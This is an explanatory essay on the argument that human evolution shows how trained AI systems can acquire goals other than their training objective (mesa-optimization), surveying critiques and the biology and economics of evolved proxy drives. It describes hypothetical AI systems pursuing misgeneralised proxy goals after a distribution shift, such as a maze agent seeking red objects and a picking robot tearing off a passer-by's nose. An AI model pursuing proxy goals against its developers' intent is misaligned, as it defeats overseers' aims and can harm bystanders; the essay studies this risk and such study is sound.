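# Humans as the standard example of a mesa-optimizer misaligned with natural selection

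## What the argument says and the terms it uses

The evolution argument, common in writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, uses the history of the human species to infer what goals trained machines may have. Natural selection shaped human beings by how well they passed on their genes, yet most people do not live in order to pass on their genes. They want food, sex, company, status, and something interesting to do. Developers shape an AI system in a broadly similar way, adjusting it repeatedly until it scores well on some measure, so the system may also end up with goals other than a high score. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the argument's usual terms. In those terms, a human is a "mesa-optimizer", which means a product of one search process that itself searches for ways to reach its own goals.

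Contraception is the standard illustration. For nearly all of human history, sex led to children often enough that people with a strong desire for it tended to leave more descendants. Contraception breaks that link but leaves the desire unchanged. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, points out that a person can know exactly why humans have a sex drive and still have no desire to replace it with a wish to reproduce.

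Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Natural selection shaped humans by one criterion, inclusive fitness (roughly, success in spreading one's genes).
2. The resulting humans pursue goals, and those goals are not inclusive fitness.
3. Under the conditions in which selection did its work, pursuing those goals tended to raise fitness. Under modern conditions it often does not, as contraception shows.
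4. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the respects that produced this result.
5. Therefore a trained AI may pursue goals other than the criterion of its training, and the difference may show only once conditions change.

Teachers still use the example. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, lecture notes based on a course at Queen Mary University of London, calls humanity "a famous example" of the problem. Hanada lists pleasure, love and curiosity as the human objectives, and writes that they matched leaving offspring in the environment where humans evolved but no longer do. As evidence, Hanada cites contraception and the taste for sweet food, which once led people to scarce nutrition and now makes them overweight. Hanada disclaims any originality, so the notes are a fair sample of what newcomers learn. Hanada does not mention in this passage that anyone disputes the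 example.

### Selection and gene frequencies

Many genes come in several variants, which biologists call alleles. If the carriers of one allele leave more surviving offspring on average than the carriers of its rivals, that allele makes up a larger share of the next generation. Nothing in the process looks ahead. Let *p* be an allele's share of the population and *s* its selection coefficient, meaning the proportional advantage in reproduction that a copy enjoys per generation. In the simplest model the share one generation later is

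*p*′ = *p*(1 + *s*) / (1 + *ps*)

An allele that starts at 10% with an advantage of 4.4% reaches about 10.4% after one generation. That looks negligible, but it compounds.

The figure of 4.4% comes from *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026), which tracked allele frequencies in the DNA of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. One variant of an immune gene, now the major genetic risk factor for celiac disease, rose from roughly 0% to roughly 20% in the last 4,000 years, with an estimated *s* of 4.4%. If a generation lasts 28 years and the variant starts at one copy in two thousand, the formula gives a rise of about that size. Most selection is much weaker. The median coefficient was 0.86% across the 479 places in the genome with strong evidence of selection. At that rate, a rare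 allele needs more than two thousand years to double its share.

Selection can also reverse direction. A genetic variant that makes people with two copies highly prone to tuberculosis rose in frequency from near 0% to about 9% between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to about 3%. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the reversal happened because the mix of diseases changed. Critics of the first premise question whether a process that favours opposite traits at different times has a single criterion at all.

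### Inclusive fitness

Counting an animal's own offspring leaves something out, because its relatives carry copies of many of the same genes. The British biologist William Hamilton dealt with this in 1964 by defining inclusive fitness: an individual's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives weighted by relatedness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, quote the weights from Hamilton's original definition, which are one-half for siblings, one-quarter for half-siblings and one-eighth for cousins. Hamilton's rule follows. Selection favours a costly act of help when

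*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper's own reproduction, *b* the benefit to the recipient's, and *r* the relatedness between them.

Field biologists can measure this. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* (Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams, 2014) draws on a long study of a small woodland bird in a valley in Sheffield. Predators destroy most of the nests, and late in the season some of the failed parents start feeding another pair's chicks. Each helper added an average of 0.292 male offspring that survived to join the breeding population. The average relatedness between helper and brood was 0.16, so the gain to the helper's genes was 0.292 × 0.16 = 0.0467. Helping also reduced the work of the chicks' father, often a relative, which added 0.0012 and brought the total gain to 0.0479. But it lowered the helper's own chance of living to breed again, a loss of 0.0287, so the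 gain exceeded the loss by about two-thirds.

Tits don't do this calculation. They recognise kin by calls they learn while growing up, and a substantial proportion of helpers end up feeding unrelated chicks. Helping birds with familiar calls is a proxy in the sense used in the evolution argument: something an organism pursues for its own sake that correlated with fitness in the environment where selection took place.

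Biologists qualify the idea that selection has a criterion. Wild and West call it an "incredibly useful approximation" that organisms come to look *as if* they were designed to maximize fitness. The philosopher Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, adds that Hamilton's accounting works only if the effects of different individuals on each other's reproduction add up. Birch thinks this is unlikely to hold exactly in real populations, though it comes close when selection is weak in a particular way. So the first premise is at best approximately true, but that is probably enough, because the argument needs only a large gap between what selection favored and what people want.

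### Loss, reward and distribution shift

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its weights. Hanada's first example is a network that sorts pictures. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels goes in as 30,000 numbers, and a single number should come out, 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. A loss function measures how far the outputs fall from the right answers over a set of training pictures. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, which direction of change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way:

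Δθ = −ε ∂*J*/∂θ

Here θ stands for the weights, *J* for the loss and ε for the step size. Suppose a toy network has a single weight and a loss of (θ − 3)². If the weight starts at 0 and ε = 0.1, it moves to 0.6, then 1.08, then about 1.46, and gradually approaches 3. The same procedure trains large networks with billions of weights.

Often nobody can supply the right answer, only a judgement of how well things went. Reinforcement learning covers this case. The network acts, a program or a human rater returns a number called the reward, and training makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely. In the simplest version the update is

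Δθ = ε *R* ∂log π(*a*)/∂θ

where π(*a*) is the probability the network gave to the action it took and *R* is the reward that followed. The reward serves as a multiplier on the step.

Both procedures only change the network's weights, and neither writes the loss or the reward into the network as a goal. Once training stops, the output depends only on the weights and the input. If several different internal mechanisms would all have scored well in training, which one emerges must depend on something other than the score, either in the network or in the procedure.

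The difference may stay hidden until a distribution shift, a change from the training conditions to ones in which old correlations may fail. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to solve mazes in which every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in all of those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the door or may skillfully navigate to the nearest red object. For humans, contraception is a comparable change because it separates sex from reproduction.

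More varied training is the obvious remedy, but it has limits. Alexander describes an imaginary strawberry-picking robot that has actually learned to throw strawberries at the brightest thing in view, which in training was a sunlit metal bucket. At dusk it throws them at a streetlight. Its makers then train it under every kind of lighting, and it tears off a passer-by's big red nose and pulls it into the bucket. Trainers can close each gap they think of, but they cannot know whether they have thought of them all.

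### The mapping and its disputed rows

The premise that AI training resembles natural selection depends on a set of pairings. An asterisk marks those that critics reject or qualify.

| Human evolution | AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection* | Gradient descent, with or without reinforcement learning |
| Inclusive fitness* | Loss or reward |
| The genome, or the brain that grows from it* | The network's weights |
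| Human drives and desires* | Whatever goals the trained network has |
| The ancestral environment | Training data and tasks |
| Modern life, with contraception* | Deployment, when people put the system to use |

Several of the asterisks come from objections collected in *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, by the pseudonymous writer peralice (2026). One is that evolution is not a person and has no goals, so it may have nothing that corresponds to a loss function somebody chose. Another is that selection among organisms and gradient descent are different mechanisms. A subtler objection concerns the pairing of genome or brain with weights. Selection acts on genomes, and a genome is only a recipe for a brain that will go on to learn for decades, whereas training adjusts the network itself. Peralice therefore considers selection's failure to instil an abstract goal through the genome extremely weak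 evidence that developers will fail to instil one by training weights. Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attacks a related use of the mapping, in which selection is a slow outer process that built a much faster inner one, human learning, and gradient descent is about to do the same.

The remaining caveats concern humans. Some critics doubt that modern people's behavior departs from maximizing fitness as much as the contraception example implies, and others doubt that human desires amount to a goal at all.

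### The weak form and the strong form

How much the argument matters depends on which of two conclusions a writer draws from it. The weak form is that an optimizer produced by selection or training *can* have goals other than the criterion it was selected on. The strong form is that trained AI *will by default* have goals catastrophically far from those its makers intended.

One good example is enough to establish the weak form of the argument. Hubinger and colleagues claim little more than this for the human example. In a footnote, they call it an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, and say they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. Hanada makes a similarly modest claim, that nothing guarantees a network's own objective will match the loss. Even peralice, whose title is plainly critical of the argument, does not object to the weak form and complains only that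 people want to go much further.

The weak and strong forms of the argument need different evidence. The human case shows that a gap can exist between the criterion a process selects for and the goals of what it produces, which is all the weak form claims. The strong form also requires evidence about how often such processes produce a gap, how large the gap is, whether the causes of the human gap are present in AI training, and whether the result would be disastrous for whoever set the criterion. Showing that most people still want children therefore weakens the case for a catastrophic gap but does not affect the claim that a gap can exist.

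Writers on both sides sometimes conflate two claims that *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* tries to keep separate. The first, which it treats as hopefully uncontroversial, is that humans do not literally optimize for inclusive fitness and regularly trade it off against other things. The second, which does not follow from the first and which it treats as more open to argument, is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

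A reader's comment under peralice's essay goes further and separates the reasoning from biology altogether. The commenter argues that low loss does not show how a network achieves it, so nobody can infer much about the network's behaviour outside training without studying it more closely. On this view, evolution is one piece of evidence for a general point, perhaps the central one, rather than the argument itself. This protects the weak form from most disputes about genes and fertility. It helps the strong form much less, because not knowing what a system will do in new conditions falls short of knowing that it will do something terrible.

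## Biologists separate what drives are for from what people want, 1960s to 1990s

The premise that humans pursue things other than fitness comes from biology and predates the worry about AI that now relies on it. Between the 1960s and the early 1990s, biologists and psychologists learned to distinguish why a behavior evolved from what motivates an animal to perform it.

### Proximate and ultimate causes

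In 1961, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate from ultimate causes using the example of a warbler that left his summer place in New Hampshire on the night of August 25. The proximate cause was that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air passed over that night. The ultimate cause was that warblers eat insects, which are scarce in a northern winter, so birds inclined to leave in time had more descendants than birds that stayed. Both explanations can be true, and the bird doesn't need to know that insects become scarce in winter.

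Two years later Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the scientific study of animal behavior, split the matter further into four questions: how the mechanism works, how it develops as the animal grows up, what it contributes to survival and reproduction, and how it arose over the history of the species. Biologists usually call the first two proximate and the last two ultimate.

People often confuse the levels by treating an ultimate cause as a secret motive, as if a mother who loves her baby really wanted to copy her genes. *Response to Buller*, a philosophical paper, rejects using evolutionary psychology in this way to find latent motives behind behavior, though it doesn't deny that minds have other kinds of hidden dynamics. If ultimate causes were hidden motives, humans would want fitness after all, and the second premise of the evolution argument would be false.

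The American biologist George Williams made a related distinction in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), between a trait's function, which is the effect selection shaped it for, and its other useful effects, which are luck. A fox that walks to a henhouse through deep snow tramples a path that makes its next trip easier, but packing snow is not the function of its paws. Williams wrote that the central problem was "not survival as such, but design for survival", and warned against judging a trait by counting offspring, since the number an animal raises depends on weather and accident as well as on how the animal works.

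Richard Dawkins then popularized the gene's-eye view of evolution in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Genes persist as copies for thousands of generations, far longer than any body that carries them. Dawkins called the things that get copied replicators, and later called the bodies that carry them vehicles. Genes act mostly by influencing how a body and brain grow, which is too slow to control moment-to-moment behavior such as dodging a predator. Dawkins compared them to a programmer who writes a chess program and then can't intervene while it plays.

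One solution is an animal that learns, with only its rewards fixed in advance. Dawkins gave a sample list of pleasant things (a sweet taste, orgasm, mild temperature and a smiling child) and unpleasant ones (pain, nausea, an empty stomach and a screaming child). An animal that repeats whatever led to the pleasant things and avoids whatever led to the unpleasant ones will mostly do things that spread its genes. Dawkins also noted that the list doesn't account for saccharin, masturbation, or a world with enough sugar in it to be dangerous.

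### Many drives and no general one

Dawkins's list does not rule out a general wish to reproduce behind the particular rewards, but a group of American researchers argued that no such wish could lie behind them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, the field formed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby joined the anthropologist Donald Symons at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

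Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, disputes the behavioral ecologist Robin Dunbar's suggestion that the great variety of social customs might come from one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied in different circumstances. Symons argues that no such rule can exist. It would be like a chess program containing only the instruction to win, which states the right goal but doesn't specify any moves.

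Cosmides and Tooby had supplied the reasoning behind this. An animal cannot observe its own fitness. The effects of eating a berry or trusting a stranger add up over a lifetime and continue in the grandchildren, too late to correct the choice. What helps also depends on the problem. Sweetness helps an animal choose fruit but not allies, and close kinship is a reason to share food with someone and to avoid mating with them. So selection should favor many mechanisms, each responding to cues that an animal can detect. Some of those mechanisms may well pursue goals, such as keeping warm or protecting an infant, but on this view none has fitness as its goal.

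In 1992 Tooby and Cosmides described organisms as adaptation executors, not fitness maximizers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later restated the idea for readers interested in AI. An adaptation executor acts on drives and habits shaped by natural selection, without aiming at fitness. Tooby and Cosmides thought it a mistake, for example, to ask how salting her eggs increases a woman's fitness. They would ask what appetite for salt humans inherited, and how it fitted the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, the period of ice ages in which much of human evolution took place.

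The chess comparison is weaker than it seems, because having specialized parts doesn't rule out a single end that they all serve. A strong chess program is also made of many specific routines, yet it makes sense to describe it as trying to win. A better test is what happens when a part stops serving the end. A chess program will sacrifice its queen, normally its most valuable piece, when that leads to checkmate, but people still want sugar even when they know all about calories.

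Symons also claims more than the evolution argument needs, since its second premise requires only that hardly anyone aims for fitness. A mind could not work with only an instruction to maximize fitness, but a mind that already had specific knowledge might want fitness as well, and anyone who has read Hamilton on inclusive fitness can adopt it as an aim.

Another remark in the same essay fits less well with the use of humans as an example of misalignment. Turke, one of the behavioral ecologists Symons was answering, had described harmful behavior in modern settings as "off track". Symons objects that there is no track to leave. A sixth finger departs from the normal human design, he argues, but maximizing fitness was never part of that design, and natural selection is not a designer that intended it.

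### What "as if" commits a biologist to

Meanwhile, behavioral ecologists continued to model animals as if they maximized fitness, often with success. In the 1970s the British biologist Geoffrey Parker studied yellow dung flies, whose males search for mates around fresh cowpats. The longer a male copulates, the more of the female's eggs he fertilizes, but each extra minute adds less than the one before and delays his search for the next female. Parker calculated that a male would fertilize eggs at the highest overall rate by copulating for 41 minutes, and real flies averaged about 36.

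Parker's "as if" is a claim about how flies behave, not about the mechanism inside them, so it doesn't require them to do calculus. In conditions like those in which the species evolved, selection has had time to remove worse responses, so a fly's behavior should come close to what a maximizer would do with the same senses and options. The claim doesn't justify predictions about conditions that the fly's ancestors never met, because many different mechanisms could produce the same 36 minutes on a cowpat but different behavior elsewhere. Similarly, "it seeks doors" predicts the behavior of Hubinger and colleagues' imaginary maze agent very well as long as every door is red, but may fail when the doors are other colors.

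Applied to humans, the "as if" became a stronger claim. John and Stamati Crook collected data on Tibetan families in which several men share a wife, and found that this arrangement promoted the men's reproduction in certain circumstances. They presented this as a test of the prediction that humans try, "consciously or unconsciously", to optimize their reproductive success. Symons doubts that such data test anything about the mind. The circumstances included estates, landlords and taxes, none of which has existed long enough to shape an adaptation specific to it. And if the data had shown that the arrangement didn't promote the men's reproduction, the Crooks would hardly have concluded that humans lack a disposition to learn useful things.

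Turke argued in defense that human consciousness evolved to deal with new social situations by imagining possible outcomes and coordinating the more specific mechanisms. If so, people might come fairly close to being general fitness maximizers even in a changed world. Symons calls the idea a tautology because it amounts to saying that, to the extent behavior is adaptive, something in the brain must be producing adaptive behavior.

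The two camps disagreed less about the second premise than this quarrel suggests. Symons reports that the behavioral ecologists "vehemently denied" that people consciously strive for fitness, and some of them thought people increase their fitness more when they don't know they are doing it. Richard Alexander, a leading figure on their side, granted that culture does not precisely follow the interests of the genes, and claimed only that it has followed them much more closely than anyone had imagined. The camps still disagreed about how close human behavior comes to maximizing fitness, but it can come close even if people don't want to maximize fitness.

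### Sweetness

Sweetness is a proxy for energy because the sweet foods available to early humans were mostly ripe fruit and honey, both good sources of energy.

There is good evidence that selection produced people's liking for sugar. Newborn babies respond to sugar water with relaxed faces and eager sucking, before they could have learned that sweet things are nourishing. Cats, which live on meat, have lost a working copy of one of the genes needed to taste sugar, as one would expect if selection maintains the ability only where it is useful. Symons lists comparisons between species among the best ways of studying adaptation, and adds that people's liking for sugar still counts as an adaptation even if it no longer helps anyone to reproduce. Fast food may reveal more about the appetite for sugar, salt and fat than the diet of hunter-gatherers does, because it shows what people choose when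 the old limits are gone.

Symons calls the old conditions the environment of evolutionary adaptedness. The term refers to the particular features of the surroundings to which a species' mechanisms are adapted, rather than to a place such as the African savanna. An environment counts as new once even one of those features leaves its historical range. For humans, sugar is now much easier to get than it once was, although gravity and the temperature of the womb have hardly changed.

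Hanada's example of people made overweight by sweet food is the usual illustration of what goes wrong. It shows that the taste for sweetness no longer tracks good nutrition, but it is weaker evidence of a loss in fitness, because much of the damage from excess sugar comes in middle age or later, after most people have had their children. Artificial sweeteners show more clearly that people want the sweet taste itself, since people enjoy diet drinks even when they know the drinks contain almost no energy.

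### Pleasure and pain

Pain signals damage to the body. The best evidence that pain is useful comes from the few people born unable to feel it. As children they bite their tongues, burn themselves and walk on broken bones, and some die young of injuries that pain would have led them to avoid.

Pain is an unreliable sign of harm, since it can persist for years after an injury has healed and gives little or no warning of carbon monoxide or radiation. A painkiller may dull a toothache while the tooth continues to rot. Most people would like the tooth fixed too, but they want the relief for its own sake.

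Other unpleasant feelings may work in a similar way, though the evidence is thinner. Symons describes Margie Profet's hypothesis that nausea in early pregnancy protects the embryo from plant and bacterial toxins. These toxins can do the most harm in the first three months, when the embryo's organs form and the mother comes to find pungent or bitter smells and tastes disgusting. A few reports describe cultures without pregnancy sickness. Nearly all of these cultures live on maize, a recent crop in evolutionary terms, and a shortage of the vitamin niacin might prevent the mechanism from developing. When Symons wrote, it was still an open question whether the sickness was otherwise universal.

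Pleasure is harder to treat as a single proxy, because it accompanies eating, sex, warmth, company and much else, and each of these contributed to fitness in a different way. These pleasures share a brain chemistry that a drug can act on directly. Symons's example comes from the anthropologist Robert Bailey's work with the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had only recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, with devastating effects on their health. Bailey knew people who would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back the same day for a supply that lasted twelve hours.

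Smoking cannabis probably harmed the men's chances of finding wives as well as their health. Among Efe men, smokers had fewer possessions, and men with more possessions were more likely to find wives. These correlations don't establish causation, since poor men may have taken up smoking for other reasons, but Bailey also saw heavy smokers choose a handful of cannabis over chances to earn large amounts of food. Symons remarks that a researcher who expects behavior to be adaptive has to look for a hidden benefit in such cases. No hidden benefit is needed to explain the smoking if people simply act on the drives they inherited.

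### Status

Status is the least obvious of these proxies, and the only one whose link with reproduction researchers have tried to measure across many societies. *Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) defines status as a person's ability to get what a group's members compete for, above all one another's respect. The hypothesis is that men who gained status had more children, so selection favored men who wanted it.

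Von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 statistical results from 46 earlier studies. They chose nonindustrial societies to limit the effects of contraception, modern medicine and a preference for small families. They counted physical formidability, hunting skill, wealth and political influence as signs of men's status, and used several measures of reproduction, from the number of wives to the number of children who survived. The overall correlation between status and reproduction was 0.19, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.31. The link was positive but weak, with status accounting for about 4% of the differences in reproduction between men.

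The result depended on how men married and on what the original researchers had counted. In the figures below, a positive number always means that higher status went with better reproduction.

| Measure of reproduction | Societies with polygyny | Monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Children born | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Survival of children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
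| Wife's age, health or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

How people got their food made little difference. The figure was 0.18 for both foragers and farmers, even though many foraging peoples are strongly egalitarian and rank might be expected to matter less among them. Herders came out somewhat higher, at 0.29, but on only 15 results. *Reproductive inequality in humans and other mammals*, which covers 90 human populations, likewise found that reproductive inequality among men varies little with how a society gets its food. Particular societies still differ a great deal. Yanomamö warriors in the Amazon had more surviving children than other men, but Waorani warriors did not, although the Waorani also grew crops in garden plots and had similar politics.

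The link is much stronger in other primates. For 53 results on male rank and mating, von Rueden and Jaeggi report 0.80 on the transformed scale they used for their calculations, or about 0.66 as an ordinary correlation. This figure is not fully comparable with the human one, which combines mating with births and survival. But the figure for human mating success alone was only 0.20.

A correlation of 0.19 is large enough for selection to act on, since the alleles that Akbari and colleagues tracked through ancient DNA spread with advantages of around one percent per generation. But the data cover men's height, herds and influence, and don't directly measure how much the men wanted status. Symons would add that counting children is a poor way to identify an adaptation. Even if fever fights infection, for example, the people with the highest fevers may have the fewest children because they were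 the sickest. The meta-analysis therefore supports the claim that status tracked reproduction, but it is only a reasonable inference that selection instilled the desire for status for this reason.

In rich countries the link between status and children seemed to have vanished, and critics took this as a serious problem for evolutionary accounts of behavior. Pérusse (1993), in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, tried to show where it had gone by asking men in Quebec about their sex lives as well as their children. The measure was potential conceptions, meaning the number of pregnancies a man's sexual activity would be expected to cause without contraception. If *p* is the chance of conception each time a couple has sex, the chance of at least one conception after *k* times is

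1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

and adding this up over all of a man's partners gives the total. Suppose *p* is 3%. A man who has sex 100 times with one woman scores 0.95. A man who has sex ten times with each of ten women scores 2.6. The measure therefore depends heavily on the number of partners, and a faithful husband can never score above 1 for the period, however active he is.

Kanazawa (2003), in *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, gives the correlation between status and number of children as 0.00 after allowing for age. The correlation between status and potential conceptions is 0.16, or 0.63 among unmarried men in their thirties. Pérusse reports that status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in potential fertility, and concludes that high-status men would have substantially more children without contraception and monogamy.

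The 62% figure deserves little weight. A correlation of 0.63 accounts for only about 40% of the variation, and the correlation for the whole sample accounts for less than 3%, so the 62% presumably describes some favorable subgroup. The sample had 433 men, but Kanazawa notes that some of the analyses used as few as 8 or 14. Pérusse calls the sample representative, but Kanazawa describes it as a snowball sample that grew out of the acquaintances of students at two universities and included only white, French-speaking Quebecers whose families had been established in Quebec for at least two generations.

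Kanazawa repeated Pérusse's analysis with a properly representative survey of Americans, using income instead of status. Men with higher incomes reported more partners and more frequent sex, while among unmarried women income had no effect on the number of partners. The direction agrees with Pérusse's result, but the effect is tiny. Among unmarried men, a difference of one standard deviation in income went with less than a tenth of a standard deviation in partners over five years. Both studies also assume that people would behave the same way without contraception, which is doubtful because casual sex would be much riskier.

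*A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* later reported a pattern somewhat like Pérusse's. Masculine traits such as height, a strong build and a deep voice, taken together, predicted mating success but did not predict reproduction. However, far fewer studies had measured reproduction, and the difference between the two outcomes was not statistically significant for any single trait.

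The more serious challenge is to the idea that status no longer brings children. Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, used Swedish tax registers to add up people's incomes between the ages of 20 and 60. In every cohort of men born between 1940 and 1970, those with higher lifetime incomes had more children. Much of the pattern arises because many men with the lowest incomes had no children. Among women born in the 1940s, those with little or no income had the most children, but in later cohorts they had the fewest.

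In *Income and fertility*, his summary of the work, Kolk cautions that Sweden's generous support for parents may limit how far the result applies elsewhere. Lifetime income also includes what a man earns after his children are born, so some of the correlation could arise because fathers work or earn more. Even so, a register of a whole country's native-born men is much better evidence than a sample of 433 acquaintances of acquaintances, and it suggests that status is a poor example of a proxy that no longer tracks reproduction in modern life. Status may still be a good example of a proxy, because even if it leads to children, men can seek it for other reasons. Men who have finished having children, or never wanted any, still mind being passed over for promotion.

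## Formal models of why selection would build in intermediate goals, 1991 to 2010

Cosmides and Tooby argued in words that no animal could guide its behavior by its own fitness. Between 1991 and 2010, computer scientists and economists developed versions of this idea in simulations and equations. Most of these models treat selection as a designer that chooses what an organism will want, and the organism as an agent with limited knowledge that pursues those wants as well as it can. The designer stands for the outcome of many generations of mutation and unequal reproduction.

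The slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* give two reasons why people's wants might differ from fitness. One is the mismatch between old tastes and new surroundings. The other is limits on what an animal can calculate or what genes can encode, which may force selection to supply simpler wants than fitness. If such limits matter, selection would have built in goals other than fitness even in an unchanging environment.

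### An inherited judge and a learning actor

David Ackley and Michael Littman built an early simulation of evolved goals, which they described in *Interactions between learning and evolution* (1991). Their creatures lived on a grid with plants to eat and predators to avoid, and each inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network took in what the creature sensed and returned a number for how good the situation was. The action network took in the same information and chose a move. The evaluation network stayed fixed for life, but the action network learned from

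reinforcement = *E*(situation now) − *E*(situation before)

where *E* is the inherited evaluation. A move that led to a better-rated situation became more likely, and a move that led to a worse one became less likely.

Ackley and Littman left selection to determine which situations the creatures' evaluation networks rated as good. Creatures that gathered enough energy reproduced, with mutations, and those that starved or met a predator often did not. An evaluation network that gave high ratings to nearby predators would train the creature to approach them, so the network would tend to die out. Populations that combined evolution with learning survived to the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one of the two. Ackley and Littman ran one successful population far past the planned end, and it eventually died out too.

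The simulation shows that selection can produce inherited goals that help a learner, but it doesn't show when such goals would be better than a plain goal of reproducing.

### Why food and not offspring

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, studied an animal facing a bandit problem. In the standard example, a gambler has several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one by playing. For an animal, the machines might be different places to look for food. Let Ψ(*c*) be an individual's expected number of offspring from consuming an amount *c*. The best place to forage is then the one with the highest average Ψ(*c*).

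Robson proved that an individual whose utility comes from Ψ can adapt rapidly to any unknown distribution of payouts, using only a simple rule of thumb and no beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proved that, conversely, any rule that is optimal for every distribution must act as if it contained this utility function. The second result concerns only behavior, so it doesn't require the brain to contain a quantity resembling Ψ.

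Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain that an animal should learn from food rather than births because it has too few offspring to learn much from them. They cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. An animal that learned only from births would need roughly 2,000 encounters of each kind to tell, with reasonable confidence, a kind with a 2% chance of success from a kind with a 3% chance. An animal can tell a rich feeding ground from a poor one in far less time.

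Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, describe the result as a division of knowledge. Over a long evolutionary history, selection has built in the information that food is good for reproduction, which no individual could find out alone. The individual knows where the food is today, since this changes too often for a genome to record. An animal that inherits a desire for food and works out how to get it uses both kinds of knowledge.

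### Utility for an agent that misreads its situation

An animal that understood the world well enough could do without a desire for food. It would eat because it wanted descendants and knew that starving animals don't have any. Samuelson and Swinkels looked for the flaw in this design.

In their model, an agent decides once whether to accept or reject an option such as a meal. Accepting leads to success, meaning survival to reproduce, with probability *p*, and rejecting leads to success with probability *q*. The agent doesn't know either probability, but it receives a noisy signal of each and turns both signals into estimates by the same fixed rule. Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0. Eating is worth an extra *y*, whatever happens afterwards.

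Let Δ = *p* − *q* be the true advantage of eating, and let δ be the agent's estimate of it. The agent eats when

*y* + δ > 0

If *y* = 0, the agent cares only about success and treats food as a means to it. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the value of *y* that gives the highest chance of success satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −*y*] = 0

The condition is that when the agent is exactly undecided about eating, eating must on average neither help nor hurt. If it still helped, a mutant that liked food slightly more would eat in more of the cases where eating is worthwhile, and would have more descendants.

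A numerical example from the paper shows how the condition works. The chance of success after eating can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood, and the agent sees it perfectly. The chance after refusing is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent takes both signals at face value. When it estimates an advantage of *t*, the true advantage averages

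1/6 + *t*/2

So when the two options look equal to the agent, eating is actually better by 1/6. The expression equals zero at *t* = −1/3, so the best *y* is 1/3.

Under the same assumptions, an agent that cares only about reproducing succeeds 50% of the time. An agent that also values food for its own sake, with *y* = 1/3, succeeds 52.5% of the time, and an agent that knew both probabilities would reach 55.6%. Valuing food therefore recovers four-ninths of the success the agent loses by not knowing the probabilities.

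The result depends on the assumption that evolution can't simply correct the agent's beliefs. Samuelson and Swinkels defend it with the example of carrots. Some people like carrots a little more than others, and selection can favor whichever degree of liking works best, however complicated the reasons. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take a much longer search through a larger space of possible brains. People can't learn this by experiment either, because nobody has enough children to discover which nutrients lead to healthy births. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule for reading every signal is an exaggeration, but any real rule must be crude compared with the variety of situations an animal meets.

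The best liking for an action doesn't have to match the action's average value. If the true advantage averages *a* + *bt* when the agent estimates it as *t*, with *a* and *b* both positive, the best liking *y* is *a*/*b*. An agent may generally overrate eating and still benefit from a liking for it, because the liking changes only close decisions. When *b* is near zero, the agent's estimate is almost no guide to what is good for it, and the best liking is overwhelmingly strong. Blinking may be an example, since it is partly under conscious control but nobody can resist it for long.

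The same logic applies to fear. Suppose a visit to a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and otherwise the visitor notices nothing. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest ill. Eating the mushroom once is twice as dangerous as visiting the swamp once, but survivors learn not to eat it again. A person who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe gets no warning, and has a 37% chance of being alive after 1,000 visits. Samuelson and Swinkels conclude that selection should instill fear of dangers that people can't safely learn about, and that the fear should persist even when someone assures them there are no snakes.

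Temptation can be useful in this framework, though many people regard it as a defect. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak within reach with one that the agent would have to hunt. Both options have the same average value in their example, but the value of hunting varies more, so the agent's own judgment of it is more useful. The best push toward a steak at hand is 3/8, and the best push toward a hunt is only 1/8. If a single liking for steak has to cover both cases, selection can supply the missing 1/4 by making it unpleasant to leave a visible steak uneaten. The agent may then wish that it had never seen the steak. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that this conflict doesn't come from an evolutionary mistake or a mismatch with modern life.

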